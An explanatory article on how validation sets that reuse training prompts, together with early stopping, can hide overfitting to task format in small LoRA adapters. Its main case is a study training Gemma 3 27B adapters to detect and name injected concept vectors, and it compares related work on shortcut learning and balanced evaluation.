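# How validation splits and early stopping can hide overfitting to task format in small fine-tuned adapters

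## What are adapters, data splits and early stopping?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on examples of one task, after its developer has completed the general training. Retraining all of a large model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) is expensive, so researchers often train an adapter instead, a small set of new weights added to the model while the original weights stay frozen. To find out whether the adapter has learned the task, they test it on held-out examples, which were not used in training. Sometimes these examples differ from the training examples only in subject matter and reuse the wording of the prompts, the text that the model receives before it answers. An adapter can then score well on the test and still depend on that wording. This is a form of overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data in a way that fails on other data.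 It is harder to notice than ordinary overfitting because researchers usually rely on held-out examples both to detect overfitting and to prevent it by early stopping, and here those examples share the training wording.

### Low-rank adaptation

A common way to build an adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of matrices, rectangular tables of weights, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, conjectured that the change a matrix needs for a new task is much simpler than the matrix itself, so that the product of two thin matrices can express it. Where the original matrix W turns an input x into Wx, the adapted model computes

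h = Wx + BAx

and training adjusts only A and B. If the input has d_in entries and the output d_out, then A has r rows and d_in columns, while B has d_out rows and r columns. The number r is the rank. Reading the product from the right, A condenses the input into r numbers, and B turns those r numbers into a correction to the output. The correction is always some mixture of the r columns of B, which is why the rank sets how many independent directions the update can use. At rank 1 the adapter computes a single number from the input and adds one fixed vector in proportion to it. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the model with a fresh adapter behaves exactly like the original until the first training step.

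The adapter's size also depends on the rank. A contains r × d_in numbers and B contains r × d_out, so together they have r(d_in + d_out) trainable numbers, compared with d_in × d_out in the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this count and mentions 4096 as an example of a matrix dimension. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-4 LoRA update to it has 4 × (4096 + 4096) = 32,768 trainable numbers, or one for every 512 weights. At rank 64, the update has 524,288 trainable numbers, about 3% of the number in the full matrix. The adapter's total size also depends on which of the model's many matrices the researcher chooses to update.

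When Hu and colleagues applied rank-4 updates to two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Very low ranks were often enough. On WikiSQL, a task of translating English questions into database queries, GPT-3 reached 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, a difference well within the normal variation between runs. Hu and colleagues did not expect low ranks to be enough for every task. They reasoned that retraining the whole model could certainly beat a low-rank update if the new task were in a different language from the original training data.

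### Loss, accuracy and teacher forcing

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In supervised fine-tuning the researcher supplies prompts together with the desired answers, and training raises the probability of the answers' tokens. In Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source training tool, the quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss:

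L = −Σ log p(y_t | y_<t)

Here y_t is the correct token at position t, and y_<t is all the tokens before it, including the prompt. The tool reports the average loss per token. A correct token with probability 0.5 contributes about 0.69, and one with probability 0.99 contributes only 0.01. Validation loss is the same average over examples not used to adjust the weights. For data made of prompts and answers, the tool by default counts only the tokens in the answers. The adapter is therefore not trained to predict the wording of the prompt, but that wording is part of the input to every prediction it makes, so the adapter can learn to use any regularity in it.

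Per-token accuracy, a coarser measure than loss, is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable guess is correct. It can stay at 100% while the loss keeps falling, because the probability of a correct guess can still rise from 0.6 towards 1. It can also overstate a model's performance on short answers. Suppose the answer is "yes" or "no" followed by an end-of-text marker, and the marker is counted. A model that guesses the word at random but always gets the marker right has a per-token accuracy of 75% on average.

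During training, and during validation by the same method, the model is given the correct preceding tokens at each position, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. In actual use, the model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) is one of several works that call this mismatch exposure bias. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes how small errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance ε of being wrong, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − ε)^L. With an error rate of 1% and 200 tokens, the chance of at least one mistake exceeds 86%.

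Bachmann and Nagarajan describe another failure, which they regard as deeper. They built a task in which a model receives the list of connections in a small network and must write out the path from a start point to a goal. Several paths leave the start, so choosing the first step requires looking ahead. For every later step, the model only has to find the current point in the list and copy its only successor. Under teacher forcing, the input already contains the correct earlier steps, and the models they trained learned to copy the later steps without learning to choose the first. A model can therefore have a high average score over tokens and still fail on the one token that requires the intended ability. For single-word answers, teacher forcing and free generation differ little, but a researcher still has to check that the model produces an answer in the expected form when it generates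 freely.

### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers usually divide their examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to make decisions such as the adapter's rank, the size of each training step and when to stop training. They use the test set only once, to measure performance after all those decisions are final. A separate test set matters because the validation set no longer gives an independent measure once it has been used to choose settings. If someone tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best validation score, that setting probably won partly by luck, so its score will tend to be too high.

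Interpreting a held-out score requires an assumption about where the examples come from. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes this assumption in terms of two mechanisms, one that generates the data and one that samples them. If both are the same for the training and test sets, the two sets follow the same distribution. In practice, researchers achieve this by randomly splitting one pool of examples. The test score then estimates performance on further examples of the same kind. Using it to predict performance in later use requires the further assumption that future cases will come from the same source and be sampled in the same way. A random split makes the test set resemble the training set, but it cannot ensure that either resembles those future cases. That depends on how the researcher assembled the pool.

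### The rule of early stopping

Training adjusts the weights in steps, each using a small batch of examples, and the researcher can pause at intervals to measure the validation loss. Early stopping is a rule for ending the run based on these measurements. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* describes two settings for this rule. The threshold is the amount by which the chosen measure must improve to count as an improvement. The patience is the number of consecutive evaluations without such an improvement after which training ends. PyTorch Lightning's *Early Stopping*, the manual page of another training library, cautions that patience counts evaluations, not epochs (passes through the whole training set). With one evaluation every ten epochs and a patience of 3, a run lasts at least 40 epochs.

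In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained adapters to report alterations to a model's activations, evaluating every 100 steps with a patience of 4 and a threshold of 0.001. In an invented run with these settings, the validation loss is 0.300 at step 100, 0.0500 at step 200, and then 0.0495, 0.0494, 0.0493 and 0.0492 at the next four evaluations. None of the last four values improves on 0.0500 by more than 0.001, so training ends at step 600, although the loss is still falling slightly. The researcher separately chooses whether to keep the final version of the adapter or go back to the saved version (the checkpoint) with the lowest loss.

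The usual reason for early stopping is that, past a certain point, an adapter may keep improving on the training examples by fitting their peculiarities while getting worse on other examples. Stopping early also saves computing time. But the rule monitors only the validation loss, so it guards only against overfitting that raises that loss.

### Overfitting to format and shortcut learning

In ordinary overfitting, the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss levels off and then rises. This happens because the adapter has fitted details of the training examples that the validation examples lack. Fitting a detail that both sets share does not separate the two losses in this way.

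Task format is everything apart from content that stays constant or recurs across examples, namely the instructions, phrasing, layout and style of answer. Content is the part that the researcher means to vary and holds out for testing. Suppose each example pairs an item of content c with a prompt f from a fixed set F. In a shared-prompt split, the researcher divides the content items at random between training and validation but uses all the prompts in F for both. The validation loss then estimates the average loss over new c and familiar f, excluding prompts outside F. An adapter that relies on some feature of the prompts in F benefits as much from it in validation as in training, and its validation loss can fall from the first evaluation to the last.

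A model can become less general while its loss on held-out examples falls. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a card game in which the player combines four card values into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training. The researchers also tested successive checkpoints with those cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the Llama model they followed most closely, accuracy under the changed values peaked early and then declined, while the loss on held-out games under the training rule kept falling. They decline to call this overfitting because it does not meet the usual criterion. The parallel with format is inexact, because they changed a rule of the game rather than the wording of the prompts and retrained all the models' weights rather than a LoRA adapter. But the result shows that a healthy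 validation curve does not guarantee that performance is holding up elsewhere.

Overfitting to format is a kind of shortcut, which Geirhos and colleagues define as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In one of their examples, a system detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, it could make reasonably good predictions while learning little about pneumonia. Testing it on more scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the hospital cue worked on those scans too. Geirhos and colleagues reserve the word overfitting for rules that already fail on test data from the training distribution.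 A shortcut works on such data and fails only on data that differ systematically from it, often called out-of-distribution data. In an adapter study, a recurring prompt can be the same kind of cue as the hospital.

### Concept injection

Concept injection is a technique for planting a known state inside a model and then asking the model about it. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, lists of numbers that later layers build on. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude models the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activations just before the answer, and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector representing the word's concept. Lindsey then added this vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the model processed an unrelated prompt. In the notation of *Emergent Introspection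 in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), the altered activation is h′ = h + αv, where v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that an injection might occur and asked the model whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. Trials without an injection served as controls. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of injection trials and raised no false alarms in the controls. Researchers dispute what such reports show, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) acknowledges the concern that shallow artefacts might explain them. Because the concept and the wording of the question vary independently, researchers studying overfitting can hold out either one, and Thompson and colleagues held out the concepts but kept the prompts the same.

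## What happened when an adapter was tested on new content with familiar prompts?

Thompson and colleagues trained adapters that detected every injected concept in their test. None of the test concepts had appeared in training, but all of the test prompts had. The researchers suspected that some of the adapters had learned something simpler than the intended ability, and their checks partly supported this.

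Thompson and colleagues were interested in consciousness. Several theories hold that a conscious system must have an internal model of its own mental states, and Lindsey's finding that Claude could sometimes report an injected concept was a possible sign of such a model. They set out to train a smaller, openly available model to report injected concepts reliably, so that other researchers could study it, and to see whether the training would help with other tasks that seem to require a model of one's own states. They chose the version of Gemma 3 27B tuned to follow instructions, a Google model with 27 billion weights.

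Thompson and colleagues changed Lindsey's procedure in several ways. Lindsey usually had to multiply the concept vector by 2 to 4 before Claude detected anything, so the model might have been reacting to unusually large numbers. Lindsey also kept injecting the vector while the model answered, which pushes it towards words related to the concept whether or not it detects anything. Lindsey also asked the model to report detection and name the concept in the same answer. A model steered towards love might say "yes" only because that gives it an opening to talk about love. In a pilot with the untrained model, Thompson and colleagues found that asking for only a yes or no made detection much rarer, as this explanation would predict.

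They therefore asked about detection and naming in separate prompts, and injected the vector at strength 1 into layer 42 of the model's 62, only over the tokens of the prompt. Training changes the model's representation of each concept, so they recalculated the training vectors every 50 steps and the validation vectors before each evaluation. Adapters trained under these stricter conditions did as well as those trained with stronger injections or with injection during the answer.

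### The nouns, the prompts and the split

The concepts were 500 nouns. Thompson and colleagues used 100 of them to compute the average that they subtracted from each concept's activations, and randomly split the other 400 into 300 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. They picked nouns that resembled Lindsey's in properties such as abstractness, and dropped any noun too close in meaning to one already chosen, such as "robbery" when they already had "stealing". This makes the test of new content fairly demanding, because an adapter could not easily succeed by treating a test noun as a near-synonym of a training noun.

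Each detection prompt combined a short explanation of the experiment with an instruction on how to answer. The researchers wrote five explanations and five instructions by hand and had GPT-5.4 generate 15 more of each. Pairing every explanation with every instruction gave 20 × 20 = 400 prompts. One explanation told the model that its processing might or might not have been altered to influence it towards a concept. One instruction was to answer yes or no, another was to answer "east" if there was an injection and "west" if there was none, and another was to answer "former" or "latter".

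The variety of answers strengthens the design. An adapter that produced "yes" whenever a vector was present would fail on the east/west prompts, where it has to read the instruction to find which word means a vector was detected. But the number 400 overstates the variety of wording, which comes from only 40 separately written pieces of text.

Each prompt appeared 30 times in the training set, 15 times with a training noun injected and 15 times without an injection, for a total of 12,000 examples. For validation and for testing, Thompson and colleagues sampled ten prompts at random and used each one five times with an injection and five times without, which should give 100 examples in each set. The sets used different nouns but had prompts in common.

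The researchers said they allowed the overlap in prompts because they wanted to test whether the model could recognise vectors it had never been given, rather than repeat old responses to familiar prompts. The design addresses that concern because each prompt occurs equally often with and without an injection, so an adapter that had memorised one answer per prompt would be right only half the time. Thompson and colleagues also said they wrote so many prompts to avoid overfitting to a narrow phrasing. But they left none of those phrasings out of training, so the test could not show whether the variety was enough.

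An injection trial in the test set combines a familiar prompt with a new vector, but a clean trial has no vector, so its input is one that the training set already included 15 times with the correct answer. The false-alarm rate on the test set is therefore measured on training inputs. It covers at most ten different inputs, because the five clean repetitions of each prompt are identical.

### Training and early stopping

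Thompson and colleagues tried LoRA ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 64 (the runs at rank 32 crashed) with several learning rates. Because of a coding error, injection stayed on during generation throughout this first sweep. They then ran a second sweep with injection over the prompt only, at strength 1, using the learning rate that had worked best for each rank.

In both sweeps they evaluated every 100 steps with a patience of 4, and every detection run in the second sweep stopped before completing one epoch. The last improvement large enough to reset the patience count came 400 steps before each run stopped, so the adapters came close to their final validation loss very quickly. Even in these short runs, each of the 20 instructions recurred many times, and the validation loss that triggered early stopping was computed on ten prompts that were also in the training set.

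The researchers took the fast convergence as evidence that a model of this size already has the ability and needs little training to express it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* independently supports this view with its finding that suppressing the internal directions associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50% in untrained models. But a model would also learn a simple shortcut quickly, so we can't use training speed to distinguish the two explanations.

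### Detection and naming of new concepts

Thompson and colleagues chose rank 64 for the final detection adapter. They then trained a second rank-64 adapter on a mix of detection and naming prompts. The naming prompts reused the 20 explanations but had 20 new instructions to name the concept in one word, or to give a set phrase such as "no match" if there was none. For comparison, the researchers tested Gemma without an adapter. It often wrote paragraphs when told to answer in one word, so they added an instruction to introspect and reply with only the answer.

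| Test result | Gemma without an adapter | Detection-trained adapter | Adapter trained on detection and naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an injection when there is one | 37.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Reports an injection when there is none | 75.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Names the injected concept | 0% | 2.6% | 84.6% |
| Says there is no concept when there is none | 51.8% | 50.6% | 100% |

The adapter trained on both tasks named 84.6% of injected concepts, and several of its errors were near misses, such as "perspicuity" for "perception". This is hard to attribute to a habit of answering, because the test nouns did not occur as answers in training. The adapter must have used information in the vector to name them. It therefore learned to turn new vectors into words, at least after prompts like those in training.

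The untrained model reported an injection about twice as often when there was none as when there was one, so something other than the injection must have driven many of its answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no false alarms across diverse prompts in experiments that, according to Thompson and colleagues, used the same Gemma model. The different wording of the questions probably explains part of this discrepancy, but the two studies also used different injection strengths. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) describes models' reports about injected concepts as narrow and sensitive to the prompt. If the untrained model's answers depend this much on wording, the answers of an adapter trained on top of it may too.

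Thompson and colleagues do not say how many trials their percentages are based on, and the percentages do not fit the design they describe. With 50 trials of each type, every percentage would be an even whole number, but 37.2, 75.4 and 84.6 are not. The untrained model's detection rates would fit 16 of 43 injection trials and 43 of 57 clean trials. That makes 100 trials in total, so the test set may have been the intended size but unevenly split between the two types. These counts are inferred from rounded percentages, and others would also fit.

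The uncertainty matters little for the main result. An adapter that detects 43 out of 43 new concepts has a true detection rate above 93%, with 95% confidence, and one that detects 50 out of 50 has a rate above 94%. Both bounds apply only to this type of noun injected into this type of prompt, and the calculation assumes the trials are independent even though they share ten prompts.

### Transfer to other tasks

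Detection training did not help the model with naming, as might have been expected if it had taught the model to use a representation of its own states. Thompson and colleagues average the results for injection and clean trials. By that measure, the detection-trained adapter scored 26.6% on the naming prompts, compared with 25.9% for the untrained model. The adapter named 2.6% of the injected concepts, which is consistent with one success in 39 trials.

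*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that naming a concept relies on partly different circuitry from detecting one. That could explain why the adapter failed to name concepts, but it does less to explain the clean trials, where the adapter only had to say that no concept was present. It made that distinction perfectly on the detection prompts, but was right 50.6% of the time on the naming prompts, which had the same explanations and new instructions.

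That drop comes from the closest thing in the study to a test on unfamiliar wording, and it would be expected if the adapter's lack of false alarms depended on familiar instructions. But the comparison is not clean, because the naming instructions also asked for a different kind of answer. An adapter trained to choose between two supplied words may have produced a word because the instructions asked for one. Thompson and colleagues do not break down the wrong answers.

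The next test was one of control. Following Lindsey, the researchers told the model to copy the sentence "The old photograph brought back forgotten memories" and either to think or not to think about a given concept while doing so. For each concept they computed

D = (1/m) Σ [cos(P_i, v) − cos(N_i, v)]

where v is the concept's vector, m is the number of tokens in the copied sentence, and P_i and N_i are the activations at token i under the "think" and "don't think" instructions. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a positive D means that the concept was more strongly present when the model had been told to think about it. They divided D by its standard deviation across the 50 test nouns to get an effect size.

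Gemma 3 27B shows this effect without any special training, though more weakly than Claude, according to the LessWrong post *intentional control of internal states in gemma 3 27b*. An adapter would therefore have had to enlarge an existing effect. Thompson and colleagues found that the effect was somewhat larger after detection training (p = 0.12) and somewhat smaller after naming training (p = 0.06), but neither change was significant at the 0.05 level. They concluded that neither kind of training transfers to control. The data give no evidence of a benefit, although a test with 50 nouns could have missed a small effect in either direction.

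The last transfer tests were small and informal. The researchers told the model that they were injecting a concept, asked it not to name the concept, and put a question about it, using six test nouns for each question:

- Asked whether the concept was living or nonliving, the untrained model and the detection-trained adapter answered "living" all six times, which was right for popes, husbands and drunkards and wrong for concrete, symbols and spears. The adapter trained on naming answered "Popes" to the first and "living" to the rest.
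- Asked where one might find the thing, the models often fell back on a bustling marketplace or a festival. The naming adapter did place soccer on a soccer pitch, but it answered "the sweet basil!" for sheep.
- Asked for the opposite of the concept, the untrained model said "chaos" for champions, for sensitivity and for damage. The naming adapter gave "champions" as the opposite of champions.

Thompson and colleagues saw no sign that the trained models did better, and they did not follow up with a larger study. With only six nouns per question, the tests could have revealed only a large improvement. The answers "Popes" and "champions" are still suggestive, because in both cases the adapter named the concept, as it had learned to do in training, even though the new prompt forbade it.

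Thompson and colleagues concluded from these results that the trained ability probably has little to do with the self-modelling that theories of consciousness describe. This is a reasonable reading of the failed transfer tests, but they are less direct evidence about format, because every test changed the task along with the wording. An adapter that failed all of them might still detect injections well when asked in new words, or it might not. The researchers do not report testing this.

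### The checks for a response bias

In pilot tests and the first sweep, even rank-4 adapters reached high accuracy. Thompson and colleagues saw two possible reasons. The model might already have been able to introspect, needing only a tiny adjustment to bring the ability out. Or the adapter might have learned a response bias, making the model answer "yes" to any question while a vector was present. They pointed out that this bias would be easier to fit into a very small adapter than a specific ability to introspect.

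The researchers checked the detection adapters of each rank in two ways. The first check used 35 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, with no injection. They wanted to see whether training had changed the model more broadly, and the exact scores were not important to them. Each question is worth almost three percentage points, so only substantial damage would have been visible. This check also could not reveal a bias that appears only under injection.

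The second check tested for that bias with 24 yes/no questions, which the researchers asked with and without an injected vector. Ten were about general knowledge, such as whether covalent bonds create ions, and ten were about the model itself, such as whether it needs to eat. The correct answer to all twenty was "no". The other four were about introspection, such as whether the model could tell at which layer someone had added a steering vector, but did not require it to look for a vector at that moment.

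Lower-rank adapters were generally more likely to answer "yes" wrongly when a vector was present. The rank-64 adapter made this error least often and detected injections just as accurately, so Thompson and colleagues chose it. They found a similar level of what they call task overfitting in the naming adapter, which also had rank 64. The overfitting they had suspected was therefore present in adapters that did well on the validation set.

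The check was useful, because without it the researchers might have kept one of the more biased adapters. But 24 questions are too few to establish much. An adapter that answered all of them correctly under injection could still have a true error rate as high as 12% on questions of this sort, at 95% confidence. The limit is 26% for one group of ten questions and 53% for the four introspective questions. Those four matter most, because an adapter that says "yes" only to questions about vectors and internal states could get the other twenty right.

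Comparisons between ranks are also unreliable. If one adapter gave 2 wrong answers out of 24 and another gave 6, Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions in small samples, would give p ≈ 0.24, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The researchers also appear to have tested only one adapter per rank, so a difference between two adapters might come from random variation between training runs. Determining whether low rank encourages shortcuts in general would require studies with more adapters and more data.

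The researchers picked rank 64 partly because it did best on the control questions, which made those questions a second validation set. A fresh set of control questions would have given an independent estimate, but only of whether the adapter says "yes" to questions it should answer with "no". It would not have tested whether the adapter detects injections when the detection question itself is new.

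### An earlier study with five prompts

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025), which Thompson and colleagues regard as the closest match to their own work, also used new concepts and few prompts. Its first version, from November 2025, describes an adapter trained on 40 concepts with five prompts and tested on 20 other concepts. At the best injection strength, the adapter succeeded on 17 of the 20 (85%). With so few test concepts, the margin of error is wide, roughly 62% to 97%, and choosing the best of several strengths makes the figure somewhat optimistic.

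Training in that version ran for three epochs, fixed in advance. Because there was no early stopping, it could not have caused any dependence the adapter developed on its prompts.

The first version of *Steering Awareness* justifies using five prompts by claiming that training on a single prompt leads the model to memorise the format. That is plausible, but the first version reports no ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to measure its effect, to support the claim. Such an experiment would have trained one adapter on a single prompt and another on five, then tested both on a sixth. The first version also doesn't specify which prompts it used in the test. The ablations in the revised version concern the layer and token position of the injection.

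In the much larger revised version, Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained adapters for seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model detected 95.5% of injections and raised no false alarms on clean inputs. They added several controls, including random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. They still trained with five detection questions. The main evaluation question, which this version names, was "Do you detect any injected thoughts?" It was also the most frequent question in the training data, so a clean test trial with that question repeats an input from training, as in Gemma's case.

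Fonseca Rivera and Africa acknowledge that they evaluated with a fixed set of concepts and prompt templates. In one of their illustrative examples, a trained model correctly reports an injection when asked about "unusual influences on your thoughts". This is not one of the five training questions, so the adapter did not always depend on their exact wording. They give no detection rate for questions of that kind.

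## What does a high score on familiar prompts leave undecided?

The adapter in the injection study would have received a perfect detection score whether it had learned to detect injections in general or only in response to prompts from its training. The score does rule out some other explanations. The same reasoning can be used to separate the explanations a score rules out from those it leaves open in any study that holds out content but reuses prompts.

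### The four cells

Each example consists of a prompt p, a content item c and an intervention z, where z is 1 if the researcher injects the vector for c and 0 if not. In a detection task, the correct answer depends on z and on the prompt's instruction about how to reply, since "yes" might mean a detection in one prompt and "east" might mean it in another. In a naming task, the correct answer is c when z = 1 and a set phrase such as "no match" when z = 0.

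The prompt of a test example may or may not have occurred in training, and the same goes for its content. That gives four cells:

| | Seen content | New content |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen prompt** | Training examples | Validation and test examples |
| **New prompt** | Empty in a shared-prompt split | Empty in a shared-prompt split |

A shared-prompt split fills only the top row. Adding more test examples of the same type makes the estimate for the top right cell more precise but leaves the bottom row empty. Clean trials don't fill even the top right cell, because they contain no content and only repeat training inputs.

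Prompts in the bottom row can also be new to different degrees. Thompson and colleagues could have kept some of their 400 pairings of explanation and instruction out of training to get new combinations of familiar parts. Keeping out whole explanations and instructions would have given them prompts with new wording throughout.

The empty cells matter because two rules that assign identical probabilities to the possible answers for every prompt in the study have the same training loss, validation loss and test score, however much they differ on other prompts. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare the problem to a lack of positivity, the requirement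 in causal inference that every relevant combination of conditions has some chance of appearing in the data. Without positivity, no amount of data can show what happens in the missing combinations.

### Balanced and unbalanced prompts

Thompson and colleagues used each prompt equally often with and without an injection, and this excludes one whole family of shortcuts. Consider a rule that ignores the model's activations and gives a fixed answer to each prompt. Let w_p be the share of examples that use prompt p, and q_p the share of those examples that have an injection. The best such rule gives each prompt its more common answer, so its accuracy is

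Σ w_p max(q_p, 1 − q_p)

When q_p is ½ for every prompt, this is exactly ½, and the best achievable loss on the answer word is ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. Features of the prompt, such as its length, its instruction or a single word, cannot predict z either, because they are computed from p, which itself cannot predict z. The adapter scored 100%, so it must have responded to the injected vector in some way.

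An unbalanced design gives no such assurance. Suppose a researcher uses four prompts 100 times each, in these proportions:

| Prompt | With injection | Without injection | Best fixed answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | Injection | 95 |
| B | 80 | 20 | Injection | 80 |
| C | 20 | 80 | No injection | 80 |
| D | 5 | 95 | No injection | 95 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | | 350 |

Half of all the trials have an injection, so the data look balanced overall, and an adapter that always answered "injection" would be right only half the time. But an adapter that memorised one answer for each prompt would be right in 350 of 400 trials, or 87.5%. It would report 175 of the 200 injections and raise 25 false alarms in the 200 clean trials, so it would look like a decent detector. If the validation and test sets had the same proportions, it would score just as high on entirely new nouns without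 ever using the activations.

Researchers in visual question answering, where a system answers questions about images, ran into this problem with real data. Many questions have a likely answer that a system can guess without the image. *Yin and Yang* (2015) addressed this by adding images to a set of yes/no questions, so that nearly every question had one scene where the answer was "yes" and a closely related one where it was "no". *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports a measure based on such pairs, and a model that guesses from the question alone scores zero on it.

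Pairs also show how much a trained system relied on guessing. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) extended the idea to other questions, pairing images that require different answers to the same question. A model trained on the older, unbalanced data answered correctly for both images in only 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer for both in 59.9%. After the same model was trained on balanced data, those figures were 17.7% and 49.4%. Balancing the data therefore removed the reward for guessing but did not ensure that the model learned to use the image. The injection adapter's perfect score shows that it responded to the vector, because it could not otherwise have gotten both versions of a prompt right.

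The text of a prompt can also reveal the content. Some researchers train one model to describe another model's activations in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks used to evaluate such methods, the describing model didn't need the activations because it could answer from the text the other model had read. The injection study avoids this weakness too, because nothing in its prompts indicates which noun the researchers injected.

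Balance does not prevent an adapter from learning a rule that combines the vector with the prompt's wording. For example, the adapter could detect some crude sign that its activations were disturbed, then give the answer it had learned for that instruction. With 20 instructions and two possible states, this would require a lookup table of only 40 entries.

### Four rules with the same score

At least four rules could still produce a high score on familiar prompts, three about detection and one about naming.

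- **The intended ability.** The adapter lets the model recognise that its internal state has changed, and the model uses this information to answer whatever question it receives about the change.
- **Wording-bound detection.** The model recognises the change, but reports it correctly only after prompts worded like those in training.
- **Indiscriminate yes.** When its activations are disturbed, the model gives the affirmative answer to any question.
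- **Naming the favoured word.** The model outputs whatever word the vector makes more likely, and the set phrase if no word stands out.

Thompson and colleagues raised the possibility that their model answers "yes" indiscriminately. Always answering "yes" would fail on their prompts that ask for "east" or "latter" when there is an injection. To pass those, the model would have to give whichever word the instruction assigns to a detection, and "yes" when the question is about something else. In a study where every detection question takes a yes or no, always answering "yes" would be enough for a perfect score.

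The naming rule is plausible because researchers take each concept vector from a moment when the model is about to write about that concept, so the vector can easily make the concept's name more likely. This effect was not strong enough to make the untrained model name any test concept, so the adapter must have added something, but it might only have amplified the effect.

The rules differ in what they predict outside the familiar prompts:

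| Rule | New prompts for the trained task | Unrelated questions during an injection | Related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended ability | Accuracy stays high | Same answers as without an injection | Improvement, if the tasks draw on the same ability |
| Wording-bound detection | Accuracy falls, perhaps to the untrained model's level | Same answers as without an injection | No improvement |
| Indiscriminate yes | Accuracy stays high unless "yes" means that nothing was injected | Wrong "yes" answers | No improvement |
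| Naming the favoured word | Accuracy stays high if the prompt asks for the word | The concept word may intrude | Names the concept when asked for its opposite or its location |

No single column separates all four. New prompts can expose wording-bound detection, but they can expose an indiscriminate yes only if the researcher also reverses some of the questions, for example by asking whether the model's processing is unaltered. Unrelated questions can expose an indiscriminate yes but not wording-bound detection. The last column is the hardest to interpret because an adapter with the intended ability might still fail a related task that depends partly on something else, as naming seems to.

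Thompson and colleagues have results for the last two columns, though some of their tests used small samples, and they have none for new detection prompts. Their control questions gave evidence that the rank-64 adapter doesn't answer "yes" indiscriminately, but some lower-rank adapters showed signs of doing so. Those adapters may not have followed that rule alone, because an adapter can mix rules. For example, it can detect injections fairly generally and also lean towards "yes" on a few other questions.

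A perfect score on familiar prompts does not change the relative odds of rules that all predict it. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of two hypotheses after a test equal their earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the result's probabilities under each hypothesis. If a perfect score was almost certain under both, that ratio is about 1. Someone who thought the intended ability twice as likely as wording-bound detection before the test should still think so after it, and after another ten thousand trials of the same type. The earlier odds need not be even. For example, varied training prompts are a reason to consider wording-bound detection less likely than it would be after training on one prompt. But that judgement has to come from other evidence, such as experiments on how models respond to new wording.

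If the rules fit the training data equally well, arbitrary details of training may determine which one an adapter learns. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this situation, called underspecification, from cases in which the shortcut beats the intended rule on the training distribution. In one such case, a system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ignoring the marks would have lowered the system's score because they reflected the doctors' judgement. In the injection task, the shortcut has no such advantage, because the intended ability would also score 100%.

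D'Amour and colleagues tested this in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained models that differed only in details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The models did equally well on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests of specific behaviours. A check on new prompts or unrelated questions therefore applies only to the adapter tested. Another adapter with the same settings and validation loss could have learned a different mixture of rules.

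### Proteins and database queries

Researchers in other fields have filled the missing cells and measured the results. In biology, many programs predict whether two proteins will bind. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, pointed out that a test pair can be new even though both of its proteins occur in training pairs. They divided test pairs by whether both proteins, one, or neither occurred in training, and tested seven prediction methods on yeast and human data.

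Ding, Tang and Guo (2016), in *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences*, list the scores by class. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a random interacting pair above a random non-interacting one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the yeast results for three of the seven methods, on the original data and on a version that Park and Marcotte built to suppress differences in how often each protein appears among interacting and non-interacting pairs:

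| Method and data | Both seen | One seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature products, original | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Signature products, bias suppressed | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Pairwise kernel, original | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Pairwise kernel, bias suppressed | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Random forest, original | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
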